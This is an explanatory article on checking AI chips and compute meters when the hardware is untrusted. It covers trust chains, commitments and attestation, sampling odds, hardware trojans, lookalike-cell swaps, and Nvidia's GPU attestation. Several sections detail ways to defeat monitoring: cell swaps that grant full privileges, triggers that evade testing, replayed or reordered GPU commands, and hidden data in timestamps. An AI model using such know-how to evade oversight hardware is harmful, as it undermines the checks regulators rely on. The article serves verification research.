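# Verifying that AI chips and compute meters behave as certified when the hardware is not trusted

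## The parties, the device and the claim to be checked

AI compute verification means checking, with technical evidence, how much computing a party's AI chips have done and what it was for. Governments have begun to write rules that depend on these facts. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computation. So far these rules rely on self-reported figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none has an independent technical way to confirm a developer's figure. One proposal is to have the hardware report the figure, but the verifier must then decide whether to trust the hardware.

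Suppose a company runs ten thousand accelerators, chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Each has a meter beside it, a small separate processor that counts the accelerator's operations. At the end of the month, the meters report a total of 8 × 10^24 operations. This number goes to an official abroad, whose government has signed an agreement that caps such work. The official cannot tell from the number alone whether it is correct. The meters may be running altered code, the accelerators may have a data path that bypasses the meters, or someone may have changed the number on its way out of the building.

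The company in this example is the host, which owns and runs the chips. Many papers call it the prover. The official acts for the verifier, which could be a regulator, an exporting state or a treaty partner. A third party, the vendor, designs the chip and signs its firmware, the low-level software that controls the device. The vendor may be based in the verifier's country or the host's, and whichever party it does not answer to has reason to worry about it. The meter is still mostly a proposal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that could be a separate chip or part of a larger one, and suggests extending OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. Ansari lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that still need research and lack working prototypes.

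### Six claims inside one number

The claim that a meter behaves as certified is better treated as a chain of smaller claims, and nuclear arms control has a method for doing this. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* starts from written requirements that both parties have agreed on. Engineers turn the requirements into a circuit diagram, the diagram into a list of components and connections, and the list into a physical layout. At each step, inspectors compare the new output with the last one they trust and check that it has the agreed functions and no others. Ruling out other functions is the hard part, because a meter that counts perfectly but also contains a hidden command to stop counting still has all the agreed functions.

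Brotz distinguishes exact comparison from functional comparison. An exact comparison checks a copy bit by bit against a trusted original and leaves very little doubt. A functional comparison checks whether two different things, such as source code and a page of requirements, match in function. It always leaves some doubt, and the tools to do it do not yet exist for many steps.

For the meter, the chain has six links:

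| Claim | How it could be false | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | It omits a low-precision number format, so work in that format costs nothing | Joint review before anyone builds the device |
| The design meets the specification | The circuit has a mode that freezes the counter | Review of the design files, functional comparison, formal proof |
| The silicon matches the design | Someone at the factory added a hidden circuit (a hardware trojan) | Oversight of manufacture, imaging of sample chips, tests of finished chips |
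| The approved firmware is running | The host has loaded a modified version | Attestation, a signed statement by the device of what it has loaded |
| The report is true | The meter receives false signals, or someone edits the figure | Signatures, recomputation of the meter's outputs, replay of a sample of the declared work |
| No work escapes the report | Unmetered chips are running in another building | Network taps, power measurement, location checks, inspection |

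All six have to hold. If a verifier is 95% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 74% sure of the number.

The last claim, unlike the others, is negative. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can easily show what it has declared but can hardly ever show that nothing else exists. It helps that chips can be counted, because the more of a known stock of computing power the declared work accounts for, the less is left for anything hidden. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) build their whole framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* on the division between declared work, which must be what the host says it is, and undeclared work, which must be absent from both known and hidden data centres.

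A check on one link usually assumes that other links hold, and good papers state which ones. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much undeclared work a host could hide from a verifier that sees only a power reading. The analysis assumes that nobody can forge the reading and that the declared computation really ran. It relies on other methods, such as rerunning the work, to prove that the computation ran. A power check of this kind can therefore help test the sixth claim only after another method has established the fifth.

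A verifier can also skip links. If it reruns a computation on its own machine and gets the host's result, what is inside the host's chip no longer matters for that result. This is attractive because the silicon link is weak. According to Harack and colleagues, no known technique can image a finished leading-edge chip, with its tens of billions of transistors, without destroying it. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews countermeasures from design through manufacture and concludes that no single one protects enough. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) recommends that the field largely give up on building processors that two rival states could both trust. However, a matching result covers only the computation that the verifier reran, and the chip may have done other things as well.

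### Two opposite fears

The verifier fears that the meter and the host will together under-report. The host fears that the meter, which sits next to chips holding its model weights, code and customers' data, might pass some of that to the verifier or the vendor. Cankaya's threat model assumes the worst case for both fears. Each side is a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and the host's side is determined to break the rules undetected while the verifier's side is determined to steal secrets.

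Arms-control engineers call the host's checking certification and the verifier's checking authentication. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, judged that either is fairly straightforward alone but that doing both at once is hard. The standard case is a detector that measures a nuclear warhead. The raw measurement would reveal the warhead's design, so the host surrounds the detector with an information barrier, layers of hardware, software and procedure that keep the data inside. The barrier also hides nearly everything the verifier would need to judge whether the detector works. The usual compromise is to release one agreed fact, such as whether a quantity is above a threshold. A compute meter that output only "below the cap" would likewise leak almost nothing, but the verifier would have very little to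 cross-check.

The host can't trust the verifier's monitoring device either. The last digits of a precise timestamp look random, so a malicious device could hide stolen data in them. In Cankaya's design, the device therefore sends no timestamps, although the verifier would like precise ones on every message, and each party notes when messages arrive. The host may also want to put its own equipment on the outgoing line to strip out hidden signals, but that equipment could edit the messages. To detect this, Cankaya's design sends a copy of the filtered signal back to the verifier's device, which compares it with what it sent.

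Each side wants to be the last to inspect the device in private, since the other could tamper with it afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the parties design the system together and that the host then certify several identical copies. The verifier picks one at random for use and takes one or more others away to dismantle. The host has approved every copy, so it can accept any of them going into service, and it cannot know in advance which copy to rig. Both parties have to guard the copies throughout, and MacArthur and colleagues concede that the practicalities of random selection are poorly understood.

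The two fears conflict only in some respects. MacArthur and colleagues listed design principles for addressing each, and the lists are nearly the same: simplicity, minimal functionality, open design, and parts that can be fully inspected. A modern accelerator has hardly any of these properties, but a small separate meter might have most of them, which is a good part of the case for building one.

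### Hash, commitment, signature and nonce

Four cryptographic tools recur in almost every scheme.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a public function computes from any piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, a small change gives an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

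A **commitment** uses a hash to fix data now so that they can be revealed and checked later. For example, in March the host writes "run 7: 3 × 10^22 operations" in its log, adds a long random string, and sends the verifier a hash of both. When the verifier asks to see the entry in June, the host sends the text and the string, and the verifier recomputes the hash. If the entry has been edited since March, the hashes won't match. The random string prevents the verifier from working out the entry early by hashing likely guesses. A host can commit to a million entries this way and reveal only the few that the verifier picks. As Harack and colleagues note, a small disclosure can therefore give evidence about a far larger body of data.

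A **digital signature** lets others check that a message was signed with a particular private key. The meter holds the private key, and everyone else can use the matching public key to check what it signs. If the meter signs "chip 417, week 9: 6 × 10^20 operations" and the host changes the 6 to a 2, the check fails. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but the message could still be false, and the key could have left the chip.

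A **nonce** is a number used once to prove that a report is new. For example, the verifier picks 58213 at random and sends it, and the meter includes that number in the report it signs. If the host resends a favorable report from last month, the verifier can detect this because the report contains the wrong number.

These tools protect data once a device has produced them. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, a paper on nearly two decades of work at Sandia National Laboratories, describes a scheme for a host and a monitor who are "mutually distrusting (and presumed deceitful)". The scheme links their authentication channels so that each party need trust only the part it contributed, and the parties can forge a record undetected only if they all collude. But the paper assumes that a sound measuring system exists and that deception can occur only in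 the handling of its data, so most of the chain in the table above still has to be checked.

### Who might cheat

Cryptographers have traditionally considered two types of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should, while a malicious one may do anything. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, adds a third type between them, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. A protocol is secure against a covert adversary with deterrence factor ε if any attempt to cheat is detected with probability at least ε. This guarantees only a minimum chance of detection, so cheating may still succeed.

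In their example, one party must send the other an encrypted circuit that could be rigged. It sends two copies, and the receiver opens one at random to inspect it. The parties then use the other. If one copy is rigged, the receiver catches it half the time. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the chance of detection ε rises to 9/10. The same odds would apply to the host-certified copies that MacArthur and colleagues describe if the verifier took away all but one, and if taking a copy apart always exposed the tampering.

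Cankaya applies the idea to AI compute. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, a detection chance just over 10% is enough. The risk also builds up over time, so a cheater who faces an independent 10% chance of detection each month has about a 92% chance of getting caught within two years.

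Hardware fits the definition imperfectly. Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol accuse a party only if that party really cheated, but chips can also malfunction. Alpay and Başaran (2026), in *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, cite studies of large fleets in which about one processor core in a thousand gave wrong arithmetic without raising an error. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone cheated. If the host can always blame a malfunction, deterrence weakens, and if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will not last long. Cankaya wants the parties to settle in advance how an investigation would escalate, but does not specify the procedure. The model also doesn't help against a state that no longer cares whether it is caught.

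How an adversary would attack depends on its means. Ansari distinguishes three tiers:

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid fees or reporting duties. They would mostly attack logic: modify weakly protected firmware, disguise workloads, exploit errors in licence checks. Signed firmware and similar existing techniques can in principle deal with this.
- **Well-resourced non-state actors** can add selective physical attacks. With tools on open sale they can infer a secret key from a chip's power use, or disturb its voltage at the moment it checks a licence.
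- **States** can open a chip, probe its wires and edit its circuits with an ion beam. This is slow work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers it implausible across thousands. The more serious threat from a state is a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which then turns up in a whole production run.

Ansari concludes that a chip need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering costs companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and a state's tampering leaves traces that inspectors can later find. The standard for states is roughly that of international nuclear inspections. Cankaya is more pessimistic about traces and doubts that seals or similar devices alone will hold against a top-tier state any time soon, so that design adds guards, cameras and sensors around the hardware. Both approaches require someone to inspect a sample of the hardware in person.

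### What a random sample can find

Suppose a fraction p of the items is bad, whether the items are chips, log entries or stretches of computation. The verifier checks n of them at random. One check misses the problem with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad item is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With a flaw rate of 1% and 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a flaw rate p, reaching 95% takes about 3/p checks. The total number of items hardly matters so long as the sample is a small part of it, so sampling can take little work even in an enormous data centre.

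Rare flaws take many more checks to find. If one chip in a thousand is flawed, 300 checks find a flawed chip only 26% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 3,000. If a single chip out of 10,000 is bad, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it. This matters more to a party that fears a leak than to one that fears a hidden training run. To hide a large training run, a host would probably have to corrupt many meters, and sampling works well against that. For a leak, one device may be enough. Harack and colleagues describe a single altered piece of hardware that lets an outsider into a protected group of chips, and they consider inspecting finished chips hopeless against it.

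The formula also assumes that the host cannot influence what is sampled or behave differently when it knows a check is coming. One remedy is to have the host commit to its records, and then to draw the sample with randomness that neither side controls alone.

The assumption most likely to fail is that a check always recognises a bad item. If a check recognises one only with probability s, the chance of finding at least one bad item in n checks becomes 1 − (1 − sp)^n. With s at 10%, that chance falls from 95% to 26% for 300 checks. A hidden circuit that stays dormant until it receives a secret signal can reduce s to almost zero, in which case every chip in the fleet could contain the circuit and still pass.

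## Checking that a chip was made to its certified design

An attacker can insert a hardware trojan, a hidden dormant circuit, at almost any point from a chip's initial design to its final packaging. Ilhan and colleagues therefore built a threat model covering design through manufacture and used it to identify the attacks that would do the most harm. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of trojans mainly in the early stages, when engineers design the chip and a factory makes it.

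### From source code to package

Engineers first describe a circuit in a hardware description language, which reads like program source code. Design software turns the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and then into a layout, a drawing of every shape on every layer of the chip. The software assembles most of the layout from standard cells, ready-made patterns for small logic functions such as AND or NOT. A mask shop uses the layout to make masks, the stencils through which the factory projects light onto silicon. The factory builds up the transistors and wiring layer by layer, and a packaging plant cuts out the chips and encloses them.

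| Step | What someone could change | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Design code | Add a hidden mode or command | A designer, or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks |
| Netlist and layout | Insert gates that appear nowhere in the code | Someone who controls the design software |
| Handover to the factory | Swap one standard cell for another in the layout file | Anyone who intercepts the file or breaks into the factory's storage |
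| Masks | Alter a shape, and with it every chip made from that mask | Mask shop staff, or someone handling the masks in transit |
| Fabrication | Alter the chemical make-up of some transistors | A process engineer, or the factory as a whole |
| Packaging and shipping | Exchange the chip, or add a second one inside the package | The packaging plant or a distributor |

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that one person with access to the layout files can swap a cell, and the ordinary production line will then carry the change into every chip. Their analysis assumes that the design contained no Trojan when it left the design house. Two rival states cannot assume this, because one of them may have influence over the vendor.

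### Why testing the finished chip is not enough

Factories test chips by feeding them inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This finds manufacturing faults well, but an attacker can build a trojan that does nothing until a rare input arrives.

Suppose a trojan freezes a meter's counter when one particular 64-bit number appears at its input. There are 2^64 possible numbers, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. If 10,000 chips all contain the same trojan, testing them in parallel cuts this to about three weeks. But the attacker can lengthen the trigger to 128 bits by adding perhaps a hundred gates, and testing the same 10,000 chips would then take about 10^18 years. The trigger could also be a sequence of ordinary-looking inputs spread over several hours, which a tester would be even less likely to hit.

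Dorschel and colleagues still recommend testing, including measurements of power use, as a complement to physical inspection, because it costs little and doesn't damage the chip.

### Comparing the design files

If the design is open, both parties can read it before the chip is made, and each can run its own software to prove that the netlist computes the same function as the code. Other software can extract a netlist from the layout and compare it with the original netlist. These checks would expose gates that a corrupted design tool had added, provided that the checking software wasn't corrupted too.

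A backdoor in the agreed code would survive all of this, since each later version would reproduce it. Baker and colleagues note that if the designer is untrusted, the verifier has to show that the design itself is clean. Formal proof can help for narrow designs, but it takes a lot of labour and is hard to apply to complex hardware. They also warn that a chip might contain a decoy, such as a well-known open-source security block that is correct in every detail but doesn't control anything. The verifier therefore has to check how the block connects to the rest of the chip.

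Vendors will resist publishing the design of a leading accelerator. Baker and colleagues suggest the loss may be smaller than it seems, because much of the leading AI chip companies' intellectual property has reportedly already been stolen.

### Looking at the silicon

Comparing a finished chip with its layout requires imaging the chip's smallest structures. Dorschel and colleagues describe two nondestructive methods. X-ray tomography can reach the necessary detail but so far requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, as its light source. Infrared imaging is easier, but its resolution is limited. The practical method is to grind or etch the chip down and photograph it with a scanning electron microscope, which destroys the chip.

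Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test of how well microscope images can reveal differences between a chip and its design files. The researchers used four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so they altered the design files, which creates the same kind of mismatch. They took several thousand microscope images and had software compare them with the files, cell by cell, without knowing where the changes were. The software found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28 nm chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

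The overall rate overstates how well the original method worked on the smallest chip, made at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues list six changes on each chip that replaced one standard cell with another. The method found all six on each of the three older chips, but only three on the 28 nm chip.

Dorschel and colleagues then asked whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They reduced each type of cell to the pattern of its vias, the small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next and appear as bright dots. They combined up to 50 images of the same cell type, which removed most of the noise. Their method found all 24 replaced cells, but it raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip, where bright blemishes in the images looked like vias.

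But the Bochum team had not chosen its replacements to be hard to see. When Dorschel and colleagues searched for the most similar cells of equal width, they found pairs with identical via patterns but different functions: five at 28 nm, one each at 40 nm and 90 nm, and none at 65 nm. A sharper image of the vias would not distinguish the cells in these pairs. Most pairs had opposite functions; for instance, one cell might pass a signal on unchanged while the other inverted it.

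To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layout of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version, or three in the 65 nm version, made the core run every program with the highest privileges. On a meter, any program could then rewrite the count. The researchers did not manufacture the altered chips, and this trojan would be easy to notice in use because it is always on. A version with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps, which would give an inspector more to find.

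Designers can avoid lookalike cells by telling the design software not to use them. When Dorschel and colleagues did this for the nine cell types in the five 28 nm pairs, the chip's area grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

All of these chips are far less advanced than today's leading ones. The 28 nm process went into volume production around 2011, while current AI accelerators use processes at least five generations newer. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, although they had only one 28 nm library to judge from. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, thousands of times as many as the four Bochum chips combined. At the Bochum team's false alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000 false alarms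 for people to check. Some of the newest processes also run power wiring across the back of the chip, which is the side these methods photograph.

A small separate meter could avoid much of this because it could use an older process and far fewer cells. Dorschel and colleagues' analysis of the 28 nm chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of human review. That excludes preparing and photographing the chip, which was slower and cost more.

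### Trojans without a changed shape

Some trojans alter a chip's doping without changing any of its shapes. Doping is the factory's addition of traces of other elements to the silicon to control how it conducts. Changing it in a few places can leave a transistor permanently on or off, so that the gate it belongs to gives a constant output. An attacker could fix some internal bits of a random-number generator this way, making its output guessable to the attacker while it still looks random to everyone else.

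Ordinary microscope images don't reveal an attack that changes only a chip's doping, the tiny concentration of foreign atoms in its silicon, because the wires, vias and transistor outlines they show remain correct. Special electron-microscope techniques can make doping visible, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that covering a whole chip at uniform quality would be costly and difficult, and they leave doping attacks out of their study. These attacks require control over the manufacturing process, so they are a more realistic worry when the factory answers to a hostile state than when the attacker is a lone outsider with access to the design files.

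### Taking samples and comparing factories

Detailed imaging destroys the chip, so an inspector can use it only on a random sample. The required sample size depends on when the tampering happened. A change to the masks appears in every chip made from them, so taking apart one chip may be enough. If someone altered or swapped individual chips later, the sampling formula from the previous section applies, which can mean destroying hundreds of chips. Sampling more chips does not help if the microscope cannot show the trojan.

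Inspection may also be slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding each of many copies down to a different layer, so that technicians can photograph all the layers at once. This is faster but uses more chips and equipment. Inspectors could also examine only the part of the chip that handles security.

Another check is to have two unconnected factories build the same design and compare the chips' outputs. A trojan added by one factory will make the outputs differ when it activates, unless the factories have colluded. This works best when the chips run side by side in service, because the inspector then doesn't have to guess the trigger. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor in the shared design, and very few factories can make leading accelerators.

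Comparison with known chips can also help detect false specifications. A vendor could understate a chip's speed, which would make a data centre's capacity look smaller than it is. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the speed approximately by comparing the chip with known devices, or precisely by scanning the chip and working out how many operations it can do per clock cycle.

### Matching a scanned chip to its code

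Baker and colleagues use "hardware design attestation" to mean the complete check of whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code that supposedly describes it. In their scheme, the inspector first checks that the manufactured layout is exactly the declared one, then that the declared layout corresponds to the declared netlist, with no extra analogue components.

Chip companies already do much of this when they investigate failures or suspect a competitor of copying. They take a chip apart layer by layer, photograph it and reconstruct the circuit from the images. For the second comparison, a verifier could instead rerun the design software and check whether it produces the same layout. This would be simpler in principle, but the software can give a different result each time, and running it on a single modern design may occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

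Nobody has yet shown that the whole check works on a leading AI chip against a state that wants to defeat it. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem and report that such problems were getting little or no research attention in early 2025. Commercial users rarely need a solution, because they trust the designer to make the comparison. Software that reconstructs a circuit from images also can't distinguish the lookalike cells from each other. Even if the scan matches the code, the parties still have to agree that the code is free of backdoors.

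### What warhead inspectors learned

Nuclear arms control has the longest experience with electronics that two rivals must both trust, such as the information barriers described earlier. According to Cankaya, three decades of work produced only extremely minimal chips that both sides could trust. Cankaya quotes an earlier paper's judgement that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Past US–Russian treaties verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers but not of warheads, partly because nobody had solved this problem.

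Researchers responded by making the devices simpler. Some proposed using computers from the 1980s, whose circuits are large enough to inspect. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no digital processors or software. It has about 500 separate parts, each around a centimetre in size. The device sends neutrons through an object and counts those that arrive within two short time windows, which correspond to energies that particular isotopes absorb. A row of lights shows the count. In a test at a US national laboratory, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a real warhead, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake.

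Kowitt and colleagues chose widely available transistors. Inspectors can X-ray each part, cut it open or test it on a bench. With an ordinary digital barrier, they would have to rule out hidden logic among millions of transistors too small for X-rays to resolve. The host's secrets are also easier to protect, because the raw detector signal passes through only 15 of the parts.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another design, by Kemp and colleagues, that uses no electronics for its most sensitive task. It protects the warhead's secrets with a physical version of a cryptographic hash.

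Even the 500-part device is not fully verified. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They have not worked out a certification procedure or dealt with the detector, the cables or the power supply.

A compute meter is also a counter, but the warhead device is only a partial model for it. The events it must count happen inside an accelerator, at around 10^15 operations a second. The meter must also sign its reports, and the circuit for a standard hash function alone takes thousands of gates. That is too many to build from separate transistors, though an old-fashioned chip with large features could hold them.

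### Build better chips, or stop relying on them

One response is to make chips that outsiders can check. Dorschel and colleagues want the makers of cell libraries to give each cell type its own via pattern. Herfurth, Weber and Reith (2025) propose an open, reproducible chip factory for Europe, so that outsiders could examine the manufacturing process as well as the design. Ilhan and colleagues would check more important chips more closely, and have neutral bodies do the checks that companies wouldn't let a rival do.

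Checking chips against their certified design could eventually give the most direct evidence about what they do, but it would come slowly. Baker and colleagues estimate that if existing accelerators turned out to have flawed security features, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Vetting only a small meter would be far cheaper. The Bochum results suggest that inspectors could already check such a chip for swapped cells if its designers avoided cells that look alike. Inspectors could not yet rule out altered doping at reasonable cost.

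The other response, proposed by Cankaya, is to do without processors that both sides trust. Hardening a supply chain takes years even when only one government has to trust the result. A simple monitoring chip may also depend on complicated ones, such as the signal processor that turns light from an optical fibre into bits. In Cankaya's design, each side therefore relies on its own digital hardware and checks the other's outputs. Both sides need to inspect only the physical barriers and simple analogue parts, such as a splitter made from two fused strands of glass.

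## Identifying the running firmware through signed attestation

A chip can match its certified design and still miscount if the host loads different firmware onto it. Imaging the silicon can't reveal the change, because firmware is stored in rewritable memory and data centres update it routinely. The usual check is an attestation report, which the device signs with a key that the host should not be able to access.

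Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most widely used AI accelerators) can already identify their running firmware through signed attestation, but Nvidia has published only an outline of the procedure. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it on an H100 from patents, the open parts of Nvidia's driver and intercepted messages.

### From a fused key to a signed report

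1. **Fused key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into fuses on the GPU. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. **Secure boot.** When the GPU starts, it first runs code from read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. Some of the firmware comes from the host's own computer, bundled with the driver, so the GPU has to check it every time.
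3. **Measurement.** The GPU hashes its firmware and settings. It then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and some of these hashes, so a change to that firmware produces a different key.
4. **Nonce.** The verifier sends a fresh random number.
5. **Signed report.** The GPU returns the nonce with 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of one component, and signs everything with the attestation key. A chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia's root key.
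6. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signatures and asks Nvidia's servers whether any certificate has been revoked. It then downloads Nvidia's approved hashes for the reported versions and compares them with the report.

Secure boot checks that the vendor signed the firmware, while measurement records a hash of the firmware that was loaded. Suppose the parties have approved version 3.2 of a meter's firmware, and the host loads version 3.1, which sometimes loses counts. Secure boot accepts 3.1 because the vendor once signed it, but the verifier can reject it because the hash in the report doesn't match that of 3.2. The report's signature and nonce stop the host from editing the hash or resending an older report.

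Every step of attestation relies on the vendor. Nvidia creates the keys, signs the firmware and publishes the approved hashes. A dishonest vendor could approve firmware with a hidden command, but the verifier can protect itself by keeping its own list of hashes for firmware it has examined. The vendor could also certify a key that sits in an ordinary computer instead of a GPU. Attestation can't detect this, so the verifier needs tests that don't rely on a key.

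### Confidential computing, from Hopper to Rubin

Nvidia built this procedure for confidential computing, in which a cloud customer's program runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of a processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. The CPU encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, and software in that virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before sending the GPU any data. The CPU must have its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

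In a compute agreement, the host is both the cloud company and the customer. The verifier is remote, and its nonce reaches the GPU through software on the host's machine. The verifier therefore also needs a report from the CPU to identify that software. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks the CPU and GPU reports in one procedure.

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was its first with confidential computing. Hopper GPUs encrypt traffic to and from the CPU but not traffic between GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, and Nvidia says it runs nearly as fast in this mode as it does unencrypted. Blackwell can in principle exchange data with a suitable CPU directly over an encrypted connection, without first copying it into a shared buffer. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver did not yet support this, and that Linux gained the first pieces of support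 only in February 2026. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the later Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the customer is computing. Ansari discusses adapting those counters to measure compute. A verifier that wants to use them in confidential mode would need Nvidia to change the firmware.

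### Open standards and designs

Several open standards and designs cover parts of this process:

| Name | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| RATS (Remote Attestation Procedures) | A common vocabulary for who produces evidence, who checks it and who relies on the result |
| DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) | A way to derive a device's keys from a fixed secret and the hash of the code it loads |
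| SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) | The messages for requesting certificates and measurements from a device |
| CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) | A file format for approved hashes |
| OpenTitan | An open design for a root of trust, the component whose correct behaviour the other checks assume; it can be a separate chip |
| Caliptra | An open design for a root of trust built into a larger chip, such as a CPU or GPU |

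Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows how the company's networking hardware combines RATS terms, SPDM messages and CoRIM files. One such device, BlueField-3, follows the DICE approach. One of its certificates contains a hash of the hardware settings and the first changeable code, and another contains a hash of the main firmware.

RATS separates the party that checks the evidence from the party that relies on the result. Nvidia also offers to check reports on its own servers, but a treaty partner that used this service would have to trust Nvidia's result, so it should run the checks itself.

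The standards let different parties' equipment work together, but they don't make a design trustworthy. OpenTitan and Caliptra help more with trust because both parties can read their circuit designs. But Baker and colleagues say that thoroughly vetted open designs for secure boot and confidential computing are still an unsolved problem, as is getting them into leading AI chips.

### Authentic firmware can still misbehave

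Nvidia describes attestation as proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware. Attestation identifies the firmware but does not show whether it counts compute correctly.

Nvidia's attempt to limit its own chips shows the difference. In February 2021 it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card with a limiter that slowed mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limiter depended on a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* mentions earlier claims that this handshake made the limiter unhackable.

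In March an official test driver, version 470.05, removed the limit. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* quotes Nvidia's explanation that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

Nvidia had signed this driver, so nobody had to break a signature or steal a key. Attestation would have passed it as authentic if the verifier accepted anything with Nvidia's signature, but a verifier with its own list of examined releases would have rejected it as unknown.

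A hash also describes the code as it was loaded, so it stays the same if someone later exploits a bug in the running firmware. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the contents of commands from the CPU were encrypted but some of the accompanying bookkeeping data were not. The host might therefore be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands sent to a GPU that had passed attestation. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

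### Connecting the hash to certified behaviour

The parties first need to read the firmware's source code, but most of Nvidia's is closed. When Gu and colleagues probed the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 locations still returned values. That was only 0.02% of the total, but Nvidia has not documented what most of these registers do or why they need to stay readable.

The chip runs a binary compiled from the source, so reading the source is not enough. Compiling the same source on two machines often gives slightly different binaries, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. In a reproducible build, the parties fix the tools and settings so that everyone gets the same binary. The host and the verifier can then each compile the meter's source on their own computers and compare the binary's hash with the one in the report. In Brotz's terms, this replaces a functional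 comparison of source and binary with an exact comparison of two binaries. The parties still have to examine the compiler, since a rigged one could add the same hidden code to both copies.

People can also miss bugs when they read code. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took some 20 person-years in the 2000s. A meter's firmware could be about that small, but the software that runs a modern GPU is far larger. Such a proof assumes that the specification is right and that the hardware executes the code correctly.

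Finally, the device has to refuse old versions. A vendor's signature on a flawed release stays valid after the vendor fixes the flaw, so the host could reinstall the old release. A common protection is a counter made of one-time fuses. Each security update burns another fuse, and the chip then rejects firmware from before that update.

Nvidia repaired its mining limiter too late to stop cards it had already sold from using the faulty driver, version 470.05. As AnandTech reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), cards shipped from mid-May required driver 466.27 or later, which shut it out. The fix had a lower version number than the faulty driver because Nvidia numbers several series of drivers in parallel. Rollback protection therefore needs a security counter separate from the version number.

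A match with the vendor's approved hashes doesn't show that firmware is current, so the verifier has to set its own minimum version. In April 2025, Nvidia's public list still included a GPU driver from 2023, as shown on a wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body.

### When the host can open the machine

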